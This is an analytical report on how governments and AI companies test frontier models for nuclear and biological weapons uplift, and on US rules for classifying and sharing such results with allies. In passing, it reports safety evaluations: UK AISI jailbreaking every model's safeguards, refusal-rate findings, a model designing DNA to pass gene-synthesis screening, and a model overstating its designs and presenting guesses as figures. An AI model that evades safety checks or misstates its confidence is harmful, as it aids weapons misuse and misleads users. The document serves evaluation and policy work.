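In 2025, WIRED quoted critics who doubted that AI adds much to nuclear risk. They pointed out that the science of weapon design is old, that materials are the main barrier, and that a model trained without secret data may have little to reveal.

The Nth Country Experiment suggested that a capable team can produce a design without AI, but its team consisted of trained physicists. If a model let less qualified people do the same work much faster, more groups could attempt it, even though no single piece of information was new.

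A stronger argument is that producing the material takes longer than designing the weapon. Suppose a country needs eight years to produce enough material and does three years of design work during that time. If a model cut the design work to three months, the weapon would still take eight years. A terrorist group with no material couldn't build a weapon at all, however good its design. AI would shorten the wait only if it sped up production of the material or helped someone steal or buy it.

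*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) reaches a similar result with a mathematical model. Design work speeds up quickly as AI improves, while physics and the rate of material production set hard limits. The risk still climbs steeply if governments delay major improvements in detection technology past about the third year. These results depend heavily on assumptions. For example, the model treats proliferation as a series of independent random events, though its authors acknowledge that real decisions about nuclear weapons don't work that way.

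Nuclear security specialists also see materials as the main constraint. In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI companies, held workshops with them together with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. The Forum's *Research Update* (30 January 2026) identifies access to high-quality nuclear material, rather than hazardous knowledge, as the main bottleneck for a malicious actor. It says AI could accelerate existing threats. For example, a model might piece together scattered public facts about a nuclear site, refine an attack plan, or write convincing messages to deceive staff. The Forum suggests that testing and strengthening security at nuclear sites may be a better focus than testing AI models.

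That conclusion is convenient for AI companies because it puts much of the burden on others. It also partly results from how the organisers defined the subject. They left out weapon design because it is difficult to study without extensive nuclear expertise and highly classified information, and looked instead at theft of nuclear material and sabotage of nuclear facilities. The discussion could therefore hardly measure how much AI helps with design. But the argument about materials doesn't depend on secret information, and it would hold even if a model were excellent at designing weapons.

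The critics' point about secret data also makes a clean test result harder to interpret. If a model performs badly because nobody trained it on the relevant material, the testers learn that this model is safe to release, but not whether their questions would expose a more dangerous one. That would matter for the classifier if NNSA had based its indicators only on what Claude said. But the agency could also draw on its own knowledge of how weapons programmes work, so the indicators may well cover dangers that the models of 2024 never displayed.

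A model trained without secret data may still reveal sensitive information. The Nth Country physicists had no secret data either. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* cites research showing that large models can generate new proofs and reaction mechanisms, and suggests that gaps in training data will matter less once models produce original scientific insights. NNSA, unlike outsiders, is equipped to measure how far this applies to weapon design. A single reassuring test from 2024 would be weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

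### Testing without secrets

Developers can still test for nuclear risks that don't involve weapon design. Amazon, for example, asked about smuggling, which avoided the limits of OpenAI's unclassified nuclear questions.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a human uplift study of an unreleased Amazon model. The researchers recruited 527 non-experts and asked each to write plans for a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attack. The 135 people in the nuclear part had taken no more than two courses in nuclear science. Each played a black-market smuggler with apocalyptic beliefs and a budget of $75,000, who had to obtain nuclear material and get it across a border. They did not have to design or build a weapon.

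In the nuclear part, 44 participants wrote a plan using only an ordinary search engine, and another 46 used the model from the start. The remaining 45 wrote a plan with the search engine on the first day and revised it with the model on the second. The researchers could therefore measure separately whether the model helped people write a plan and whether it helped them improve one. Technical specialists and experts on terrorism or organised crime graded the plans without knowing which ones involved the model.

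Gupta and colleagues set a demanding standard for "material uplift". The model had to improve both new and revised plans on at least one measure, such as accuracy or likelihood of success, and both improvements had to be statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scale. The nuclear plans did not meet this standard. Experts rated the technical instruction in 26% of the model-assisted plans as equal to an expert's or better, but gave those plans on average only about an 8% chance of success.

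The radiological results were more worrying. A radiological weapon spreads radiation or contamination without a nuclear explosion. Of the model-assisted radiological plans, 68% reached the expert level for instruction, and the model met the standard for material uplift. On average, the experts gave the plans about a 23% chance of delivering the weapon and a 21% chance of causing mass casualties. The plans were written or revised with the model's help, so these figures do not measure how much the model itself added. Amazon then updated the model's content filter and trained the model further to resist the kinds of request that had caused concern. In a repeat of the test, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

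The nuclear part of the study found "no material uplift", but it could have missed a small improvement, or one that appeared only in the new plans or only in the revised ones. Its participants were beginners, while a real smuggler might have contacts or inside knowledge that a model could help exploit. Nobody could carry out a plan, so the chances of success are only the experts' estimates. Even so, the public has much more information from this study than from NNSA. Another institute could also repeat it without American nuclear secrets, because the tasks stop before weapon design begins.

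The Frontier Model Forum's AI-Nuclear Workstream aims to give developers a shared understanding of threats, tests and safeguards, and the Forum's January paper proposes tests that use no sensitive or classified information. Anthropic also promised to share its approach to the classifier through the Forum so that other companies could build similar filters with NNSA.

### NNSA's testing infrastructure

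In December 2025 NNSA started a $28.4 million project to modernise its computer systems, with money from the federal Technology Modernization Fund. The fund's *Modernizing National Emergency Response and Artificial Intelligence Security Infrastructure* lists three parts, only one of which includes AI testing. That part is meant to let NNSA "rapidly build, deploy, and rigorously test AI models for nuclear security". The other two automate the tracking of wildfires, which can threaten nuclear sites, and move a tool for assessing radiological emergencies to the cloud.

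The fund does not say how much each part will receive. Even the third part covers building AI tools as well as testing them, so the testing budget is at most $28.4 million and probably much less. The fund lists 37% of the money as transferred to the agency and about $7.8 million as committed to spending.

The project description says that NNSA's limited AI infrastructure "prevents rapid evaluation of models for nuclear security threats". NNSA had tested some Claude models by then, but the description suggests that it could not easily have met Memorandum 25's 30-day deadline for every major release from every developer. Even if Washington were willing to share everything, there might be no NNSA result for the model an ally is worried about.

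### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The company had refused to lift its ban on military use of the technology for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Most agencies had to stop immediately, but the Pentagon had six months (PBS, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*). On 4 March the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk (Arms Control Today, *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

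The order affected the Energy Department, NNSA's parent. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reported on 6 March that, according to an NNSA spokesperson, the department was reviewing "all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology". The department's use of Claude went beyond the nuclear tests. Claude was available throughout Lawrence Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory with nearly 10,000 scientists and researchers, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026). The department did not answer when FedScoop asked about its plans to phase Claude out.

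Neither NNSA nor Anthropic appears to have said publicly whether the red-teaming stopped. An order to stop using a product does not obviously forbid the government from testing whether it is dangerous. But NNSA was running Claude on its own secure systems with Anthropic's help, and a cautious official might well have counted that as use.

Some classified work with Anthropic took place despite the dispute. In June an unnamed US official told the Associated Press that intelligence agencies had worked with the company to test its Mythos model on highly sensitive government computer systems. The official said Mythos found weaknesses within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them that quickly (Finley, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). The agencies were using the model to look for flaws in the government's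 own defences, so the test doesn't show whether NNSA was still asking Claude about nuclear weapons.

The dispute poses less risk to the classifier. Anthropic already has the list of indicators and runs the classifier on its own systems, so the classifier could keep running without contact with NNSA. Anthropic would need the agency's help to update the list as threats change, or to check a new model's answers against the secret ones.

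## How is biological risk tested, and how much of that testing is classified?

Most of the public evidence on AI and biological weapons comes from unclassified tests, many of them run by companies and nonprofits. On written questions about laboratory work, the best models now outscore people with doctorates in the field. The largest published laboratory trial, held in mid-2025, found no significant benefit for beginners from using AI, although later work suggests that newer models would help them more. It is unclear how much classified testing takes place. Memorandum 25 required the Energy Department to set up a pilot project for classified testing, but no official appears to have said publicly whether the pilot went ahead or what the results were.

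### Why biology is less secret

Officials can classify only information under the government's control, so the results of a nonprofit's laboratory trial or a company's own red-teaming are normally not classified, even when they are alarming.

Much of the expertise is also outside government. Anthropic developed some of its virology tests with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the contractors Deloitte and Signature Science. The same people often work for both government and industry. Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, recalls that at Signature Science "the badge said industry but the work was for the US government". SecureBio's *2025 in Review* mentions a biology research contract from CAISI and a role in a European Union contract for biological evaluations.

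Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* that skill is one of the main barriers to making a biological weapon, because the starting materials occur in nature and a person of modest means can buy the equipment. A would-be nuclear bomb maker's main problem is getting material such as enriched uranium, which an AI model can't supply. Yet the law protects nuclear knowledge most strongly and leaves most biological knowledge open, even though knowledge and skill are a larger part of the problem in biology and an AI model can explain laboratory techniques.

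Some information relevant to a biological test is still likely to be secret. Governments hold intelligence on groups that want biological weapons, records of past state weapons programmes, and assessments of weaknesses in their own defences. Testers could use this information to choose realistic scenarios or to decide how worrying a score is. They need it less for marking answers, which they can usually check against published science and with outside experts.

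### Knowledge and troubleshooting questions

The Virology Capabilities Test consists of questions about problems that come up in laboratory work on viruses. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while the leading model in the original study scored 43.8%. In September 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 58% for Claude Mythos 5.1 on an updated version of the test. The company treats any score at or above the experts' average as notable. Models passed that average in 2025, so the test can no longer show that a leading model is harmless.

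The British government has published similar results. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one in biology and one in chemistry. Experts scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. The best models scored about 60% higher than the experts in biology, which implies a score of roughly 61%. On biology troubleshooting questions, experts scored 44% and the best models scored almost 90% higher than that, which implies about 83%. Models also overtook experts in mid-2025 on questions that included photographs of laboratory work, such as a dish of bacteria.

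These tests measure the quality of written advice, but they provide little evidence about whether a beginner would know what to ask, notice a mistake in the answer, or have the manual skill to follow it.

Testers have good reason to keep their questions private, but this rarely requires a secure facility. If questions leak, developers may accidentally train models on them, which would make the scores meaningless. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test of the GPT-6.2 models in which OpenAI avoided this problem by using 21 experimental results that seven academics had not yet published. The model had to estimate how likely each experiment was to support a hypothesis. A question set would need stronger protection if its writers had drawn on a past weapons programme, because the choice of questions could reveal which steps had been difficult in that programme.

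### Expert red-teaming

Anthropic tested how far Mythos 5.1 could take a specialist towards a complete plan. Experts in virology, biosecurity and biological and chemical defence developed catastrophic scenarios using a version of the model with its safeguards removed, then rated its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning that the model saved an expert meaningful time. No expert has yet given any Anthropic model a 4, the level of a world-leading specialist.

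The experts considered most of the scenarios largely feasible. They also found that the model overstated what its designs could achieve and presented guesses as figures. Users who knew enough to challenge the model caught these errors, while others carried them forward. A red team of specialists may therefore get more out of a model than a beginner would.

Anthropic also ran a defensive exercise in which five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the teams included specialists in plant disease, but graders could not reliably tell those teams' plans from the others'. Seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. This suggests that AI can make up for a lack of specialist training, but there were only five teams, and none worked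 without AI for comparison.

Anthropic concluded from all its tests that Mythos 5.1 might significantly help people with basic technical training make a known weapon, and it applied safeguards on that assumption. It judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare specialists needed to develop a new one. It had reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5 in June, but called that "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups.

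Other red-teamers test the safeguards. UK AISI has bypassed them on every system it has tested. In one comparison of two models released six months apart, its experts took 10 minutes to get the older model to answer a wide range of requests about biological misuse, and more than seven hours to do the same with the newer one. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that a 2026 OpenAI model refused only 66% of high-risk biological prompts. The best systems refuse more than 90%.

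The transcripts are the most sensitive product of red-teaming. A plan is more dangerous once an expert has marked it as feasible, because the reader no longer has to judge whether it would work. Anthropic published the ratings without the plans. If a government expert's rating relied on classified knowledge, the transcript might have to stay in a secure facility, for the same reason that an annotated article about nuclear weapons would.

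### Agents and biological design tools

An AI agent can search databases, run specialised software and act on the results. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* notes that this extra software can make a system more capable than the model alone, and can produce help the model would otherwise refuse. Testing only the chatbot may therefore miss part of the risk.

UK AISI asked agents to design plasmids, which are circular DNA molecules used in genetic engineering. The agents could find the necessary sequences online when given general instructions, but they struggled to assemble a complete design. Results were stronger in Anthropic's 2026 tests, where Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, both above the 0.80 threshold for concern.

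Anthropic also tested whether the model could design DNA that would get past the checks gene-synthesis companies run on orders. The model met all the criteria for one of ten disease-causing agents. This result is hard to interpret, because Anthropic doubts that a passing design would work in practice and plans to drop the test.

Some developers of biological AI tools withhold parts of their methods to limit misuse. In October 2026, UK AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* introduced a test, built with SecureBio, of whether AI coding agents could recreate these tools from the limited information available. If they can, withholding the details gives less protection than the developers expected.

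Tests of AI agents can produce a design that someone could try to use, so their outputs need more protection than quiz answers do. These tests can also expose a weakness in a defence, such as the screening of DNA orders. Officials might well want to classify such a finding, but the companies that screen orders would need it to fix the problem.

### Studies of people with and without AI

The results of uplift studies depend heavily on whether the task takes place at a desk or in a laboratory.

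Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biological problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, and they beat experts on three of the four question sets that experts had also answered. That multiplier is an estimate from a statistical model, not a simple ratio of the scores, and the critique *Novice Uplift?* points out that accuracy rose from only about 5% to 17%. However, the models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the best answers the models could give.

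UK AISI found a large effect on planning. Non-experts who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people using the internet alone. Odds differ from probability, so if 10% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 34% of the AI group would have, not 47%. The institute also had some AI-generated protocols tested in a laboratory to check its scoring.

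Laboratory evidence is weaker. At Los Alamos, Romero-Severson and colleagues asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to modify harmless bacteria to produce a precursor of insulin. Three of the five people with AI succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, the AI group would still get at least three of the four successes by chance about 26% of the time. The study mainly showed that such an experiment was possible.

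The nonprofit Active Site ran a much larger trial between June and August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report that 153 beginners worked in an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. Their tasks used a harmless virus and together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had AI models with the safety filters off, while the other half had only the internet. Assessors did not know which group a sample came from.

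Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 procedural steps that the researchers tracked. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

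So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group to succeed. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The result still makes a very large benefit from those models unlikely.

One explanation for the result was that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and can't easily get from text. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reanalysed the participants' conversations and found that the models' frequent wrong advice, including about which materials and methods to use, was another cause. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. The 2025 trial is therefore poor evidence that today's models are harmless, although better advice does not guarantee that beginners would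 succeed.

Experts also disagree about how much inexperience protects against misuse. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports this, since more than half of the people without AI learned to grow cells, which the trial's researchers had expected to be hard. But about 94% of all participants failed to complete the core tasks after eight weeks, even though they did not have to stock the laboratory themselves.

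A small study can also give false reassurance, because it can miss a real effect. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus with help from either the company's Beam model or Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The company concluded that neither model materially helped the novices, but acknowledged that the sample was small, that one participant's result was an outlier, and that the findings were not statistically significant. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

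None of these laboratories needed to be secret, because the researchers used harmless substitutes. The sensitive part is the reasoning that connects the substitute to a real weapon. A government might know from a past programme that beginners usually fail at a particular step, and choose a harmless task that resembles it. The experiment could take place in an ordinary laboratory even if the reason for choosing the task were classified.

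### What governments have published

The most detailed government results are those from UK AISI and Los Alamos. Other bodies have acknowledged biological work in general terms.

| Government body | Biological work | What it or its partner has disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Questions, protocols, design tasks and tests of safeguards | Trends and comparisons with experts, without the details of high-risk tasks |
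| UK AISI | Laboratory studies with novices | A brief summary |
| Los Alamos, with OpenAI | Laboratory pilot with ten employees | A full paper with methods and results |
| CAISI | Biology research contract with SecureBio | That the contract exists |
| TRAINS | Joint work on biological and chemical security | The subject and the first member agencies |
| Energy Department | Coordinating assessments of chemical and biological threats | Its role |

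The pilot at Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory, shows that a secretive institution can publish this kind of work. The laboratory says it designed the experiment and OpenAI supplied the models. OpenAI had announced in 2024 that the tasks would stand in for more complex ones that could be misused. Using stand-in tasks made publication easier, but outsiders cannot tell from the publication whether the laboratory has done other, classified biological tests.

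UK AISI has published only a small part of what it knows. It had tested more than 30 models by the time it released its first trends report, and until then it had shared results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The report shows trends and does not compare specific models, so a foreign official worried about a particular new release would learn little from it. The institute now also says it shares its chemical and biological findings with allied governments, but it does not say whether any of those findings are classified.

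### Should governments classify biological tests?

The case for secrecy is in one way stronger for biology than for nuclear weapons. A person who learns a useful biological detail does not also need a rare, closely guarded material, and nobody can take the detail back once it is public. If a published result names a model, an attacker could also learn which one to use. Publishing a test result that reveals a gap in a country's defences is dangerous until someone closes it.

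Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) argues that publishing results lets third parties scrutinise the methods and helps improve the science of evaluation. For example, the published result of the Active Site trial seemed to support the view that beginners lacked practical skill, until researchers at SecureBio and the think tank RAND read the transcripts and found how much of the advice was wrong. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* could examine Anthropic's judgement because the company had published its tests and reasons.

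UK AISI says that novices in its laboratory studies who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no such link in the one task where they looked for it. The difference might come from the tasks, the models or the way UK AISI measured use, but outsiders can't tell because the institute has withheld the data and published only a brief summary.

Classification would keep the findings from many of the people who could act on them. NIST named the National Institutes of Health as one of the first members of TRAINS, so some federal health experts may have access. But local health departments, hospitals and gene-synthesis companies employ few people with clearances. A warning that models were getting better at evading DNA screening would be of limited use if gene-synthesis companies could not read it.

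Governments and researchers can also withhold dangerous details without classifying them. UK AISI publishes scores but not its high-risk tasks. Active Site's advisory board, which included specialists in virology and national security, assessed the risks of publishing the trial and authorised publication. One member represented the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body that had helped fund the trial. A board like this is faster and more open than a classification office, but readers have to trust its independence.

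Classification is easiest to justify when a test draws on intelligence or exposes an unfixed weakness. It is much harder to justify for overall scores and methods, because private groups already publish these for the same models. Classifying all government testing would hide the government's contribution while leaving most of the information public.

An allied institute can write its own biology questions, as UK AISI did, or hire the same outside experts that CAISI uses, but it would still lack American intelligence on would-be attackers.

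## What must happen before a US secret can go to another government?

An American official who wants to send an ally a classified finding about an AI model must first know which kind of secret it contains. Restricted Data can go abroad only under a special nuclear agreement, and only for purposes that Congress has listed. Congress wrote most of that list in the 1950s, and it is doubtful whether the list covers tests of commercial AI models. Officials have more freedom with national security information, which they can generally share if doing so benefits the United States, the recipient can protect it, and the agency that produced it agrees. One report can contain both kinds of secret, so an ally may be able to receive only part of it.

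### When an AI model's answer is Restricted Data

To decide which nuclear information is Restricted Data, Energy Department officials start from a list of presumptions in the Code of Federal Regulations. They generally presume that detailed weapon designs, the vulnerabilities of American weapons and the critical steps in producing nuclear material are Restricted Data, and that basic physics, civilian power reactors and the general effects of nuclear explosions are unclassified. A test question about how a power reactor works could therefore probably go to any ally, while a question that depends on a detail of weapon design could not.

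The Nth Country physicists' work was secret from the moment it existed. Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI “Born Secret”?* that the same could be true of a model's answer, even if the model pieced it together from public sources. They rely on a 1979 case in which the government sued *The Progressive* magazine to stop it from publishing an article on how to build a hydrogen bomb. The writer had used interviews and public information, but the government argued that the article was dangerous because it combined ideas that nobody had disclosed together before. The court granted a preliminary injunction. Zhang and Henderson add that an open model's weights might also be "born secret" if people could retrieve nuclear secrets from them.

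This is an academic interpretation, and the 1979 ruling does not bind other courts. Under the separate rule for private work, an answer on a company's servers may also stay outside the category until the Energy Department's leaders classify it in writing. But NNSA's testers must protect the same answer as soon as they think it might contain Restricted Data, and have a trained classifier review it before it leaves their group.

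### How Restricted Data can leave the country

The U.S. Code's *Policy of Commission*, part of the Atomic Energy Act, bans any exchange of Restricted Data with other nations except under section 144. That section, which appears alongside the Code's *Access to Restricted Data*, has four provisions for sending the data abroad. The Energy Department now has the role that the text still assigns to the Atomic Energy Commission.

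| Provision | Lead department | What it can share | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 144(a) | Energy | Data on civilian reactors, producing nuclear material, health and safety, and other peaceful uses | No data on designing or making weapons |
| 144(b) | Defense, with Energy's help | Data needed for defence plans, training, assessing potential enemies, or compatible delivery systems | The recipient contributes substantially to mutual defence |
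| 144(c) | Energy, with Defense's help | Data needed to improve the recipient's nuclear weapons, and data on military reactors | For weapons data, the recipient has already made substantial progress in developing weapons |
| 144(d) | Energy, with Defense's help | Data needed to account for nuclear material or weapons, verify a treaty, or set international standards for classifying nuclear data | Sharing promotes the security of both countries |

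Only section 144(b) allows a transfer to a regional defence organisation as well as to a single country. NATO receives American nuclear information this way, under the marking ATOMAL.

All four provisions require an "agreement for cooperation" between the governments. Section 123 of the Act (U.S. Code, *Effect of international arrangements*) requires the agreement to state its terms, duration and scope. The recipient must guarantee that it will not pass Restricted Data to unauthorised people, or beyond its own jurisdiction, without American consent. For an agreement under 144(b), (c) or (d), the Energy or Defense Secretary submits the text to the President, who must decide in writing that it will promote the common defence without unreasonable risk. Congress then has 60 days of continuous session to block the agreement by enacting a joint resolution.

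Even after an agreement is signed, the Energy and Defense Departments must determine together that the particular data can go to that recipient under the agreement, unless the President decides personally. Other agencies can then deliver the data if the President has authorised them. President Eisenhower gave the CIA this power in 1960, for intelligence purposes, and President Kennedy gave it to the State Department in 1962. The orders printed with the Act don't mention the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, so CAISI would presumably have to work through one of the departments that already has the power.

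Moving information out of the Restricted Data category does not always make it easier to share abroad. If the Energy and Defense Departments agree that information relates mainly to the military use of nuclear weapons, they can relabel it Formerly Restricted Data. American agencies then protect it much as they protect other defence secrets, but they still need an agreement under section 144(b) or (d) to send it abroad.

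The Energy Department and the Director of National Intelligence can move intelligence about the nuclear programmes of other countries, and of groups such as terrorist organisations, into a separate category called Transclassified Foreign Nuclear Information. The Act does not require an agreement for cooperation before information in this category goes abroad. However, an assessment that draws on American Restricted Data stays in that stricter category unless officials specifically move the assessment too.

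### Do the Act's purposes cover tests of commercial AI models?

No public ruling from a court or the Energy Department appears to settle this, so any answer is a legal interpretation. The most promising basis for sharing is section 144(b), which allows the sharing of data needed for "the evaluation of the capabilities of potential enemies" in using nuclear weapons and other military applications of atomic energy.

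A lawyer who wanted to share a test could argue that a model is part of an enemy's capabilities. If a hostile government can use a commercial model to speed up its weapons programme, judging that programme properly requires knowing how much the model helps. Section 144(b) does not limit "potential enemies" to governments, so the same argument might work for a terrorist group. It also expressly covers design information. In 1958, Congress removed the section's bar on data that would reveal important information about the design of a weapon's nuclear components.

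This reading faces strong objections. The Act refers to an enemy's capabilities in the "employment" of weapons, which most naturally means how the enemy would use weapons it has, not whether a chatbot could help it design one. The Act's reference to other military applications is broader but still covers only what an enemy does. A routine test before a model's release examines a product that millions of people may use, and often doesn't concern any particular enemy. The data must also be necessary for the permitted purpose, and an ally might be able to judge the threat from NNSA's conclusion without seeing the test questions.

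The other provisions fit less well:

- Section 144(a) could cover a question about producing nuclear material, but it excludes weapon design, the subject on which allies most need American help.
- Section 144(c) covers weapons data that a country needs to improve its own weapons. Testing a chatbot does not do that.
- Section 144(d) could support talks between governments about which AI outputs they should all treat as secret, since it covers standards for classifying nuclear data. It does not obviously cover the results of a test.

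The argument from section 144(b) is therefore strongest for a narrow request. If American and allied defence officials are assessing a particular country's weapons programme and want to know whether a certain model could help it, sharing a few test questions seems defensible. A standing exchange of secret nuclear questions between civilian AI institutes would be much harder to justify under the section's wording.

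A new agreement for cooperation could not solve this by itself, because it must still serve one of the purposes in section 144. Congress could add a purpose to the list. The United States could also use a treaty, because a later "international arrangement" overrides any part of the Act that conflicts with it. That term covers treaties and international agreements that Congress has approved, but not ordinary agreements for cooperation.

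### National security information

The White House's 2009 order on national security information requires a person to have a clearance, have a need to know, and sign a nondisclosure agreement before receiving secrets. The Energy Department's regulations still cited the order in July 2026. A US agency can usually pass another agency's secret to a third agency without asking, unless the agency that originated it has marked it as needing permission.

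An agency can send the secret to a foreign government only with the originator's consent or with authority from a statute, the order and its directives, or the President. The recipient can be "any element of a foreign government" under the order, so a government AI institute qualifies in principle, just as a foreign spy agency does.

The more detailed rules depend on who produced the secret. For military information, officials follow the National Disclosure Policy. The Defense Security Cooperation Agency's *National Policy and Procedures for the Disclosure of Classified Military Information* describes the policy as a set of criteria, limits and release arrangements for all departments that share American military secrets. For intelligence, officials follow directives from the Director of National Intelligence.

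An NNSA test result might be neither military information nor intelligence, in which case the main requirement would presumably be NNSA's consent, along with any internal Energy Department rules. A result from the NSA could fall under the rules for military information or the rules for intelligence, because the agency belongs to the Defense Department and also produces intelligence.

The Department of Defense's *Disclosure of Classified Military Information to Foreign Governments and International Organizations* (1992) implements the National Disclosure Policy. It divides military secrets into eight categories, such as equipment in service, applied research and military intelligence. The highest classification level that officials can share varies by country and category, so a country might qualify for Secret information about equipment but not about research. None of the categories was designed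 for AI evaluations. Applied research may be the closest, but its definition concerns possible military applications, so a test of whether the public can misuse a chatbot fits it poorly.

Officials must also be satisfied that disclosure serves American foreign policy, does not put military secrets at unreasonable risk, and goes no further than its purpose requires. The recipient must give the information substantially the same protection as the United States does. Finally, the United States must gain at least as much as the information is worth. This condition favours institutes with something to offer in return, such as UK AISI, which has its own test results. A new institute with no evaluations would need to show some other benefit to the United States.

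Officials must get approval from the right authority before they promise, or even imply, that military secrets will be available. A diplomat setting up an AI partnership therefore can't offer classified results as part of the deal without that approval.

### How intelligence agencies mark what allies can see

The rules for intelligence more openly favour sharing. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Foreign Disclosure and Release of Classified National Intelligence* makes it US policy to share intelligence with foreign governments when doing so is lawful and "clearly in the national interest". The Federation of American Scientists' *On Foreign Disclosure of U.S. Intelligence* (2015) dates the directive to March 2013 and its publication to October 2015.

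Under the directive, "disclosure" means showing a secret to a foreign official who doesn't get to keep a copy, while "release" means handing over a copy. Agencies could therefore take the more cautious option of letting a British evaluator read an American AI test result in a secure room without keeping a copy, although the same approval rules would apply as for release.

Intelligence agencies put release instructions on the document. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *ICD 710* sets up the marking system, which covers classification, limits on distribution and permission to release. "REL TO" followed by a list of countries means that the originator has already approved release to them. "RELIDO" lets an authorised release officer decide without asking the originator. Agencies treat a document created since 28 June 2010 as RELIDO if it has no marking that restricts its release.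 If a marking restricts release, the officer must ask the originator.

These markings save time only if the writer considers allies from the start. The directive tells agencies to use restrictive markings as little as possible and to separate what allies can read from the rest. One way to do this is to write a tear-line, a version of the report at a lower classification.

### Security agreements and originator control

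A security agreement is a promise to protect secrets, and it does not oblige the United States to share any. Under the Department of Defense's directive, the recipient must agree to use the information only for the stated purpose, report any leak promptly and let American security experts visit to review its practices. Everyone who sees the secret must have a clearance from their own government and a need to know. Two countries without a general security agreement can put these conditions into one that covers a single programme.

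The recipient must also agree not to reveal the information to a third country, or even admit to having it, without written US permission. This rule, called originator control, applies for as long as the information stays secret. If British officials wanted to include an American test score in a report for Canada, they would have to ask the United States first, even if it would have been willing to give Canada the score directly.

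American officials likewise cannot pass on another government's classified information without that government's express written consent. All parties to a joint test must agree before its results can be shared. A joint evaluation by UK AISI and CAISI could be harder to share with Japan than an American one, because both governments would have to approve.

### The procedure in order

The Defense Department's directive requires officials to log every approval and refusal in a database, but there seem to be no public figures on how many requests about AI succeed. The likely points of failure below are therefore inferences from the rules.

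1. Officials classify each part of the finding. A trained classifier applies existing guidance to nuclear material. If no guidance fits, the Energy Department's director of classification has 30 days to say whether the information is already classified, and up to 90 days from receiving it to make a new decision. Staff must protect it as at least Secret Restricted Data in the meantime. Questions about AI are new enough that guidance may well be missing, and three months is a long time in the life of a frontier model. Mixed reports cause another problem. Writers must mark which parts of a document contain national security information, but they can usually omit such markings for Restricted Data. If a document is Restricted Data only because of how it combines harmless items, they may not mark individual parts at all.

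2. They find out who has authority to disclose each part. For Restricted Data under 144(b) or (c), it is the Energy and Defense Departments together. For military information, it is a designated official in the part of the Defense Department that produced it. For intelligence, it is a release officer, who must be a government employee. This step is likely to fail if the office that wants to share the finding did not produce it. CAISI might hold a copy of an NNSA or NSA result and have the closest contact with an allied institute, but no power to approve the transfer.

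3. Disclosure officials and lawyers check that an agreement covers this kind of information at this level. A country can have a good agreement with the United States that covers the wrong thing. An ordinary security agreement does not permit the transfer of Restricted Data, and a nuclear agreement limited to military reactors would not cover weapon design.

4. They check the people and the building. The foreign government decides whether to clear its staff, then gives the United States a written assurance that the named recipients have the right clearance. When the information is going to an industrial site, the assurance should also cover how securely the site can store it. American officials decide whether the recipients need to know the secret. An institute that has recruited quickly from universities and technology companies may have excellent evaluators who lack clearances, or cleared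 staff with nowhere to keep a secret document.

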